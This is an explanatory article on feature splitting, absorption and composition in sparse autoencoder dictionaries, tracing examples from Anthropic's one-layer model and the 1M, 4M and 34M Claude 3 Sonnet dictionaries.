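# Feature splitting and feature families in million-latent sparse autoencoder dictionaries

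## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into a dictionary

Feature splitting is a pattern that appears when researchers train sparse autoencoders of different sizes on a language model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that reconstructs this activity by adding together a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower entries often replace one broad entry, as when entries for algebra and geometry replace one for mathematics. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described the pattern in a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la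 Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported one of 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. The added entries may pick out finer concepts that the model itself uses, or they may be a by-product of how SAEs learn. The answer bears on whether a complete list of a model's concepts exists.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for a token is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Together they form an activation vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 describe activations in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Bricken and colleagues instead used the activations of the 512 neurons in their model's single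 layer.

Reading the numbers one at a time works poorly. A single neuron in the one-layer model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. The paper starts from the idea that a feature, a property of the input that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions.

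The overlap is more tolerable when the features occur rarely. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A regular pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Suppose one feature is present with strength 1, and we measure every feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. The feature itself measures 1, its two neighbours measure 0.31 and the two far corners measure −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every measurement and setting negatives to zero leaves only the correct feature, although its value shrinks to 0.69. Now suppose two features that are not neighbours are present together, each with strength 1. Each measures 0.19, while the absent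 feature between them measures 0.62. The method then picks out the wrong feature, so the arrangement works only if such coincidences are rare.

Researchers again disagree about how much real networks rely on superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the standard evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they stand. A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Both arguments are about neurons, but the residual stream has none, and its individual coordinates have no special meaning, so researchers still need a method for finding meaningful directions there.

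### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE looks for those directions without being told what they are. Its hidden layer has many more units than the activation vector has numbers. Each unit is a latent, with one set of weights for detecting something in the activation and another for writing it back. For an activation vector **x**, the encoder computes how strongly latent *i* fires:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

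Here **e**ᵢ is the latent's list of encoder weights, *b*ᵢ is a constant that sets its threshold, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' decoder directions **d**ᵢ, plus a fixed offset **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the loss averages the following over many activations:

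$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The other term is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total amount of firing, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each firing strength by the length of **d**ᵢ. Otherwise, training could halve every firing strength and double every decoder vector, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

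The trade-off appears in a small example where an SAE with five latents and an offset **b** of zero receives the activation **x** = (1.3, 1.6, 0.5).

| Latent | Encoder weights | Threshold constant | Before ReLU | Firing strength | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1) |
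| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.06 | 2.00 | 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.56 | 0 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |

Only latents 3 and 4 fire. The reconstruction is 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0.5), which misses the original by 0.1 in one coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 and the loss is 0.26. Latents 1, 2 and 3 could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with strengths 1.3, 1.6 and 0.5, but the penalty alone would have been 0.1 × 3.4 = 0.34. The loss is therefore lower for the approximate reconstruction with two latents than for the exact one with three.

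Researchers want to keep the number of active latents low, but that count provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute. The penalty pushes every firing strength towards zero, including those of latents that should fire strongly. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero, so the loss is the squared error alone. In the table, TopK with *k* = 2 would again keep latents 3 and 4, and with *k* = 1 it would keep only latent 4.

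Fixing the number of active latents does not remove the pressure towards sparsity, because a latent that covers two features lets another latent be active. Experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) support this for BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. When that number was too low, the SAE mixed correlated features.

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over more powerful methods for finding sparse sums partly because it is weaker. Its encoder resembles a layer of the language model, so it can extract roughly the same features that the model itself could. A stronger algorithm might recover features that the model cannot use.

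### Terms for describing a dictionary

Many papers, including those of Templeton and colleagues, call the units of an SAE "features", but a unit may or may not match anything the model represents. *Latent* is a better word for the unit, with *feature* kept for the model's own property. Latents and features can differ widely. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

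*Dictionary size*, or width, is the number of latents in an SAE. It includes *dead* latents, which never fire over a large sample (usually 10 million tokens); the others are *alive*. Size can therefore overstate how many latents are in use. About 65% of the latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead. *L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. The example above has a dictionary size of 5 and, for its one activation, an L0 of 2.

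To compare two latents, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the table, latents 2 and 4 have a cosine of 0.8, and latents 1 and 2 have a cosine of 0. The formula also works between two dictionaries if they describe the same point in the same model. It measures how similar the latents' contributions to the reconstruction are, not whether they fire on the same tokens. Latents 2 and 4 have similar directions, but only one of them fires on this activation. A *feature family*, a group of latents related in meaning, can therefore have different members depending on whether researchers group latents by similar direction or by shared firing.

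### Splitting, absorption and composition

Suppose a small dictionary has one latent that fires on every mention of a bird, and a larger dictionary instead has separate latents for seabirds, songbirds and birds of prey. This is *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one and divide its cases among them. A person can still detect birds by watching all of the narrow latents.

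*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose the larger dictionary keeps its bird latent and gains one for penguins. The bird latent fires on gulls, robins and hawks, but not on penguins. The penguin latent's decoder direction now contains a share of the bird direction, so the reconstruction loses nothing. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *A is for Absorption* and traced the effect to hierarchy among features. Every penguin is a bird, so firing both latents incurs a larger sparsity penalty than firing one that carries both meanings. They class absorption as a harmful variety of splitting. A clean split leaves no general bird latent, whereas absorption leaves one that looks reliable but misses some birds.

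*Composition* can occur without a hierarchy. A model might represent the language of a sentence (French, German, Spanish or Italian) separately from its type (statement, question or command). Seven latents would cover everything, with two active on each sentence. A dictionary with twelve latents could instead have one for each pairing, such as "question in French". Only one would need to fire on each sentence, so the larger dictionary would be sparser without containing anything new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with colours and shapes, where a latent for "blue square" replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square".

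Composition can be mistaken for splitting. A researcher who starts from the question latent in the smaller dictionary will find latents for questions in French, German, Spanish and Italian in the larger one, and may record a split into four. Starting from the French latent instead gives a split into French statements, questions and commands, so the "question in French" latent belongs to both splits. In a *nested split*, by contrast, each narrow latent fires only where one particular broad latent fires, so the latents form a tree.

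### Two readings of a split

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of features which an SAE of unlimited size would return. On their account, the model makes fine distinctions and stores related features in nearby directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so it covers a cluster with one broad latent, while a larger dictionary separates the cluster into individual features. They also suggested why such narrow features might help a model. Their dictionaries contained many latents for the word "the" in particular kinds of text, such as physics. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, its prediction of the next word could only add what tends to follow "the" to what tends to appear in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics lets the model predict the next word more precisely.

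Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, proposed the opposite explanation, that the model has one feature for "the" and another for mathematical prose, and the sparsity penalty creates a latent for the pair because they occur together so often. A larger dictionary has room for rarer combinations, such as "the" in topology, so its latents look more specific. Some of the added room is wasted, because combinations of common features can take up latents needed for rare features.

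Both accounts predict that the narrow latents will lie close together. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the latents' similar effects on the model's output, while Till attributes it to a component they share. If the directions for "the", mathematics and physics were equal in length and at right angles to one another, then "the" plus mathematics and "the" plus physics would have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5, even if the model stored no combined feature. A cluster of similar decoder directions is therefore poor evidence for either account.

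Feature splitting could come partly from the sparsity objective and partly from distinctions the model itself makes. Bricken and colleagues accepted that their L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity, but held that the narrow features were real to some extent. The dispute is over how much of the splitting each account explains. If the sparsity objective creates the splits, a narrow latent's direction should be roughly the sum of a few broader ones, which Till suggested testing, and changing the objective should remove many of the splits. If the model makes the distinctions, they should survive that change, and the narrow directions should affect the model's output in ways that the sum of the broader ones does not.

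## Splitting in one-layer dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in a very small language model. One attention block moves information between tokens, one layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the model then predicts the next token. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and recorded the activity of the 512 neurons. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of these activation vectors.

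The researchers chose a small model partly because it probably has fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary of practical size might cover them all. The effect of each latent is also easy to read in a small model, because very little happens between the neurons and the prediction. A latent's decoder direction translates into a list of tokens that it makes more or less likely. SAE training uses only the activations, not these effects, so if a latent that fires on Arabic text also makes Arabic characters more likely, the match is evidence that the model uses whatever the latent picks out.

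Many latents in these dictionaries are of little use. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary the researchers examined most closely, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Such rare latents mostly have no clear meaning, and they made up most of the widest dictionaries, as Templeton, Batson and Henighan later noted on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. For *Open Source Replication and Commentary* (2023), Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model. More than half of the SAE's latents fired very rarely, and almost all of those had nearly the same encoder weights. The clearest evidence on splitting therefore comes from the smaller dictionaries, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

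### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 encodes any computer file, such as an email attachment, as text containing only letters, digits, "+" and "/". The result usually looks like a random string. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on all the tokens of such strings. The dictionary of 4,096 had three latents that together covered roughly the same tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

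One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both made largely the same next tokens more likely, but the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues traced this difference to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so it cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". The token after a single-digit token is therefore not a digit, even if the string is random.

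The remaining latent followed no obvious rule, but it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which provided a clue. Each base64 character stands for a six-bit number, so four characters make up 24 bits, or three bytes. The characters I, C, A and g stand for 8, 2, 0 and 32, which in binary are 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000. Divided into bytes, these 24 bits are 00100000 repeated three times. That byte is a space in ASCII, the standard code for plain English text, so "ICAgICAg" encodes six spaces.

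The researchers then decoded the strings on which each of the three latents fired most strongly. Decoding works only from the start of a group of four characters, so they used whichever stretch of each string gave the most readable characters. The top strings for the puzzling latent contained ASCII text. None of the top strings for the letter and digit latents did, even though choosing the most readable stretch could make a random string look like text.

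The three latents had similar decoder directions. Their encoder weights were also similar, but less so, which helps keep each latent from firing on the others' tokens. The three therefore seem more alike when compared by the cosine between their decoder directions than by the tokens they fire on.

The split suggests that some narrow latents match distinctions in the model. The digit latent is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the tokenizer presumably also joins digits in ordinary text, so a general feature for single digits could combine with a base64 feature to give the same prediction. The ASCII latent is harder to explain as a combination, because only a base64 string can encode text in base64. Leask and colleagues later cited the same split as a challenge to the idea that SAEs find one standard set of units.

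### The graph of mathematics and physics latents

In the dictionary of 512, three latents fired on tokens in technical writing. To trace how these split, Bricken and colleagues drew a graph that links latents from dictionaries of different sizes. They based the links on firing rather than on decoder directions, using a measure called masked cosine similarity. Suppose two latents fire with strengths *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ on token *t*, and *A* is the set of tokens on which the *a* latent fires. The cosine of their firing strengths over that set is:

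$$s_A = \frac{\sum_{t \in A} a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t \in A} a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t \in A} b_t^2}}$$

The researchers calculated the same quantity over the tokens on which the *b* latent fires and kept the larger of the two values. They drew a link if this value exceeded about 0.4, which kept the graph small enough to read while still showing some of the detail.

If each latent always fires at the same strength, *s*_A is the square root of the fraction of *A* on which both latents fire. If a broad latent fires on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 100 of those, the value is √0.1, or about 0.32, over the broad latent's tokens and 1 over the narrow latent's tokens. Keeping the larger value ensures that the graph links the pair, however rare the narrow latent is.

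The resulting structure was "more complex than a tree". A latent in one dictionary could split into several narrower ones in the next, but latents could also merge, so that one narrow latent was linked to several broader ones.

Some of the merging could be due to the low threshold of 0.4. Because 0.4 squared is 0.16, two latents that fire at constant strength are linked if they share at least 16% of the rarer latent's tokens. A narrow latent that shares 80% of its tokens with one broad latent and 20% with another would score 0.89 and 0.45, so the graph would link it to both, even though a tree would describe it fairly well.

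Other merges would remain at any threshold. A latent for "the" in physics fires only where a general "the" latent and a general physics latent would both fire, so it would score 1 with each. Bricken and colleagues often found that small dictionaries had latents for a word or for a type of text, while larger ones had latents for a particular word in a particular type of text. Such latents form a grid of words and contexts, as composition would produce. The graph is a single example, so it does not establish how common either kind of merge is.

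The narrow latents also had more specific effects on the model's predictions:

| Dictionary size | Latent | Words it makes more likely to come next |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | "the" in mathematical prose | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | "the" in machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | Abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | Gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

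These effects show that the narrow latents carry information that affects the prediction, but not that the model stores each as a separate feature. If the model had one feature for "the" and another for topology, the sum of their directions would also make "quotient" more likely.

### Latents that fire on a single token

The small dictionaries also contained many latents that fired strongly on one token, apparently every time it occurred. Bricken and colleagues found this odd because a transformer can learn which tokens tend to follow a given token without using its neurons.

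The researchers' explanation was that each of these latents stood for a cluster of features. One latent in a small dictionary fired on "P" at the start of words such as "Pattern", where the tokenizer had split off the first letter as its own token. Larger dictionaries had many "P" latents, which fired in different contexts and made different tokens more likely. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025) describes these latents as splitting over several rounds. However, the researchers found the narrower "P" latents by manual inspection, not with the similarity measure they had used for mathematics and physics.

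One of their control experiments suggests another source for single-token latents. They shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. This SAE had even more single-token latents, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature". Such latents can therefore arise from the tokens in the text alone, without any learned features to merge. The "P" example shows that splitting can explain some single-token latents, but given this control, it probably doesn't explain all of them.

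Single-token latents are less puzzling in the residual stream, which carries information about the current token from the start. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, Smith had already found that most of more than 3,000 latents in a small model's residual stream responded to single words or combinations of words. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) later examined 3.5 million latents across five models and found that single-token latents were concentrated in the first layer and became much rarer with scale. A large number of them is therefore more puzzling in a dictionary for a neuron layer than in one for the early residual stream.

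### Hundreds of latents for "the"

As the dictionaries grew, many of the new latents responded to a particular token in a particular context. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that fired mainly on "the", each in a different kind of text. Other common words, such as "a" and "of", had similar sets of latents, as did punctuation marks. It obviously makes sense for a model to represent "die" differently in German, where it is an article, and in English, where it is a verb, but the researchers had not expected separate latents for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics.

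They described the puzzle in terms of local and compositional codes, which Olah (2023) illustrated with coloured shapes in *Distributed Representations*. A *local code* has one unit for each combination, such as "red circle", while a *compositional code* has separate units for colours and shapes. To represent 50 common words in each of 200 kinds of text, a compositional code would need 250 units and a local code 10,000.

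The local code gives the next layer more flexibility. With a local code, a neuron that fires when the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. A compositional code makes this impossible because the weights would have to meet contradictory conditions. The weights for "black" and "circle" must add up to more than the threshold, and so must those for "white" and "triangle", so all four must total more than twice the threshold. But the weights for "black" and "triangle" must add up to at most the threshold, and so must those for "white" and "circle", so the same four must total at most twice the threshold.

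In these terms, Bricken and colleagues asked whether the local code comes from the SAE's L1 penalty or from the model itself, which might use such a code to make sharper predictions. If it comes from the penalty, a better method would recover separate features for "the" and for physics.

As a made-up example of what sharper predictions require, suppose that a feature for "the" doubles the odds of "Lagrangian" against some neutral word, and that a physics feature multiplies the same odds by ten. The effects of separate features add up in the model's raw scores for each token, so their effects on the odds multiply, giving a factor of 20. If "Lagrangian" follows "the" in physics papers so often that the right factor is 100, the model needs something specific to the combination to supply the remaining factor of five.

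This argument is strongest for a one-layer model, where nothing after the neurons can combine "the" with physics. A deeper model could keep the two features separate in its early layers and combine them later. The many "the" latents in the one-layer dictionaries are therefore limited evidence about what happens in the middle of a large model.

Detecting "the" in the activations also would not show whether the model has one feature for it or hundreds, because a classifier could succeed in both cases. Olah gives the similar example of a local code that has units for red shapes but none for red itself. A simple classifier could still identify red objects by adding up all the units for red shapes.

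### The conjecture of "true features"

The conjecture that there is an idealized set of "true features" could explain all of these observations. A single-token latent would be a cluster that needs further splitting, and the three base64 latents would have come from splitting such a cluster. Researchers would not need to find the right dictionary size in advance, because a small dictionary would still be a usable summary. In their announcement of the results, Bricken and colleagues compared the number of latents to a knob that sets the resolution at which researchers view the model.

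The conjecture also had to explain why related latents have similar directions. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features spread out roughly evenly to limit interference. But when Bricken and colleagues plotted the decoder directions from the three smallest dictionaries on one map, latents for the same subject formed tight clusters, even when they came from different dictionaries.

They suggested that the clusters form mainly because related features have similar effects on the output. For example, any feature that fires on full stops should make a space followed by a capital letter more likely. Several such features would need similar patterns of neuron activity, and therefore similar directions.

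This model's 512 neurons write to a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Two directions could differ greatly in those dimensions and still lead to the same predictions. The explanation therefore describes only a plausible tendency for similar effects to involve similar directions.

A second model, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, provides some evidence that the latents are not just accidents of training. Bricken and colleagues matched each latent in the 4,096 dictionary to the latent in the second model's dictionary whose firing was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons, and the base64 letter latent had a match at 0.85. They suggested that the two SAEs might have split some features differently, which would explain some of the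 poorer matches. They also acknowledged that this evidence is limited, because both SAEs used the same method on similar data and could produce the same artefact.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* proposed counting features by measuring how much information it takes to describe a dictionary together with its firing strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to describe, but sparser firing takes less. On synthetic data, the best trade-off between information and reconstruction error occurred when the dictionary size matched the true number of features. A similar result on a real model would have been significant evidence for a true number of features there. On the one-layer model, however, the measure did not generally track how sparse or interpretable the latents were. Some SAEs with hundreds of latents active at a time needed less information than much sparser ones.

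The researchers kept finding more latents, including rarer ones, as they enlarged the dictionary, and concluded that they had not exhausted the features of a model with only 512 neurons. Replacing the neurons' activity with the reconstruction from the 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79% of the neurons' contribution to the model's predictions, while the reconstruction from the 131,072-latent dictionary preserved 94.5%.

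Bricken and colleagues conceded that the question of the correct number of features "may not be well-posed". A feature might be a continuous range of values, which they called a feature manifold, instead of a single direction. Anthropic had given the example of curves in an image, which can have any orientation. A vision model covers them with about ten neurons, each for a range of angles, but twenty narrower ranges would describe the curves just as well. If some features of a language model have this form, larger dictionaries could split them indefinitely without approaching a correct number.

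### Expectations for larger models

Bricken and colleagues expected the main obstacle in larger models to be engineering. A dictionary 100 times as wide as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and finding rare features might require a large part of the text on which the model itself had trained. If the one-layer results carry over, dictionaries for larger models should have the following properties:

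1. **Continued splitting.** Several narrower latents should replace a broad one as the dictionary grows, as later happened with San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.
2. **Clusters of related latents.** Latents with related meanings should have close decoder directions, both within a dictionary and between dictionaries of different sizes.
3. **Small dictionaries that work as summaries.** A small dictionary should cover roughly the same subjects as a large one, in less detail. Many latents on subjects that the small dictionary misses altogether would count against this.
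4. **Merging as well as splitting.** Some narrow latents should have links to more than one broad latent, so a tree should not fit all of them.
5. **Distinct effects on the output.** If the narrow latents match true features, they should change the model's predictions in ways that a sum of broader latents cannot.
6. **An end to splitting.** If the model has a finite set of true features, splitting should stop once the dictionary is large enough. If it has feature manifolds, splitting could continue at every size.

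## Splits and neighbourhoods in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported results from training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because it has fewer dimensions than a layer of neurons, so training takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the model to contain abstract features. They also believed that large models often spread a single feature over several layers. The residual stream sums the outputs of earlier layers, so it should combine most of the pieces of such a feature, but not any that later layers add.

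The researchers trained three dictionaries of different sizes, 1M, 4M and 34M. The table gives each dictionary's size, its share of dead latents and the number of its latents that the researchers linked to San Francisco. The counts of alive latents are calculated from the sizes and the rounded shares of dead latents.

| Dictionary | Size | Dead | Alive (millions) | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
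| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 | 11 |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained.

Some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely. A latent that fires on average once every 10 million tokens has about a 37% chance of not firing in the 10-million-token sample. The 34M dictionary probably has more of these rare latents than the smaller ones, so its count of live latents may be somewhat too low.

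### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

The 1M dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary had two, and the 34M dictionary had eleven. Templeton and colleagues described this as feature splitting because the latents in the larger dictionaries had decoder directions close to the original's and related but more specific meanings. They set no numerical threshold for closeness. The pattern resembles the base64 split in the one-layer model, but it occurs at a far larger scale and involves a subject unrelated to tokenization.

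From the 1M dictionary to the 4M and 34M dictionaries, size increased 4-fold and 32-fold, but the number of San Francisco latents increased only 2-fold and 11-fold. The number of alive latents grew at a rate closer to that of the San Francisco latents, increasing 2.7-fold and 11.4-fold. In each dictionary, roughly one alive latent in a million was about San Francisco.

This calculation uses one example, and a starting count of one latent is too small to give a reliable rate. The researchers also picked the example because it had split. If other subjects followed the same pattern, the number of latents per subject would grow about as fast as the dictionary, leaving little room for new subjects. The earthquake latents described below give reason to doubt that the pattern is general.

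The 34M dictionary contains at least two general San Francisco latents, so the eleven latents did not necessarily replace the general one. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the model a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and ranked the dictionary's latents by how strongly they fired. They left out any latent that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift, since some latents fire on almost any image. A latent for the bridge ranked first. The next two both fire on descriptions of places and things in San Francisco, and on the city's phone numbers. The researchers did not report whether these two are among the eleven.

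If they are, this is not a clean split. For this picture, it does not look like absorption either, because the general latents fired alongside the bridge latent. But one picture is weak evidence, particularly since the SAEs were trained only on text. The general latents might still fail to fire on some written mentions of the bridge.

Written mentions of the bridge also activate several latents at once. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five latents of the 34M dictionary that fired most strongly were for:

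1. the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
5. the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The 34M dictionary has a latent for this particular bridge and also latents for more general properties it shares with other things. A dictionary that only replaced broad latents with narrow ones would not include the second, fourth and fifth latents listed above.

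The bridge latent also has several possible ancestors in the 1M dictionary. Besides the San Francisco latent, that dictionary has one for popular tourist attractions, which fires on the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge, and one for transit infrastructure, which fires on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. A researcher could reasonably describe the bridge latent as a narrower version of any of the three. Merging looked like this in the one-layer model's graph of mathematics and physics latents, but Templeton and colleagues did not draw such a graph for Claude 3 Sonnet.

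Weak activations would also complicate a test of whether the San Francisco split is nested. Almost all of the bridge latent's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, but its weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. If one of those bridges is in another city, the latent fires where a San Francisco latent should not. The split could then fail a strict test of nesting but pass one that ignored weak activations.

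### Earthquake latents with no counterpart at 1M

The 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The 1M dictionary has nothing similar in that neighbourhood, and even its latents with the closest directions seem unrelated to earthquakes. The earthquake latents are therefore novel rather than a result of splitting.

The earthquake latents had no broader ancestor at 1M, such as a latent for natural disasters or geology, with a direction close to theirs. This suggests that a small dictionary leaves some subjects out, rather than covering all of them in less detail. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, which would explain why some subjects appear only as the dictionary grows.

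Even without a counterpart to the new earthquake latents, the 1M dictionary may still represent some information about earthquakes, because several latents together can describe something for which none of them is specific. For instance, the 1M dictionary has a California latent that fires most strongly on the text after the word "California", and one of its top examples is a list of Californian disasters that starts with earthquakes. If such latents carry part of the information, the new earthquake latents may partly represent what the smaller dictionary spread across several latents. Comparing decoder directions one pair at a time would not reveal this, because each of the older latents might overlap only slightly with the new ones.

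### Three neighbourhoods

Templeton and colleagues looked at the neighbourhoods of a few chosen latents, measuring closeness by the cosine between decoder directions and including latents from all three dictionaries. A neighbourhood can therefore contain a broad latent from the 1M dictionary, the narrower latents that replaced it in the larger dictionaries, and latents for other subjects.

**The Golden Gate Bridge.** The latents closest to the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the 34M dictionary include some for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National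 Park and Solano County are further away, and some for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, are further still.

The researchers concluded that distance between decoder directions corresponds roughly to how closely concepts are related, but the concepts are related in different ways. Alcatraz is physically close to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Isle of Skye is another tourist attraction, and Gavin Newsom and *Vertigo* are neither places nor narrower versions of the bridge. Nearby latents can therefore belong to a feature family without being the result of a split, since a family can also contain latents for things that people often mention together.

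The latents around an immunology latent in the 1M dictionary form several distinct clusters. A cluster near the top of the map covers weakened immune systems, including immunosuppression and the diseases that cause it. The latents down and to the left of it cover, in order, colds, flu and other illnesses, immune responses, and organ systems involved in immunity. Those down and to the right cover microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, and then techniques such as vaccination. A separate cluster at the bottom covers immunity outside medicine, such as legal immunity.

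Legal immunity is not a branch of immunology, but its latent might be in the neighbourhood because the latents share a component for the word "immunity", or for the more abstract idea of protection from something. Cosine similarity alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The neighbourhood shows that latents can be close without belonging to one subject that a smaller dictionary would cover with a single latent.

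**Inner conflict.** The neighbourhood of a 1M latent for inner conflicts and dilemmas has regions with different themes, though it does not separate cleanly into clusters. Latents for balancing trade-offs are next to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while latents for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are some distance away. Anthropic's summary also mentions relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

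The caption to the map in that summary refers to "clusters", although Templeton and colleagues wrote that this neighbourhood has no clean ones. People can evidently disagree about whether the same latents form clusters. If the inner-conflict latents do form a continuous spread, it is unclear how many latents a dictionary should use to cover them, as it is for the curve detectors in a vision model.

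### Cosine similarity and UMAP pictures

A cosine is easier to interpret when compared with what chance would produce. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, but if it has 10,000 dimensions, two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Even the closest of 11.7 million random directions to a given one would have a cosine of only about 0.05. Trained decoder directions are not random, so unrelated latents may well have higher cosines, but a value of 0.5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

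A neighbour's rank is less informative than its cosine similarity, because every latent has a nearest neighbour even if nothing in the dictionary is related to it. This happens when the earthquake latents are compared with the 1M dictionary. A high cosine, as with the latents for "the", can mean either that the model stores two similar features or that the latents only share a component.

The maps lose further information because a page has only two dimensions. Suppose the eleven San Francisco latents share a component, so that every pair has a cosine of 0.5. All eleven are then equally similar, but at most three points on a flat page can be equally far from one another. Any map of the eleven must therefore place some pairs closer together than others, and a reader could mistake the closer pairs for subfamilies.

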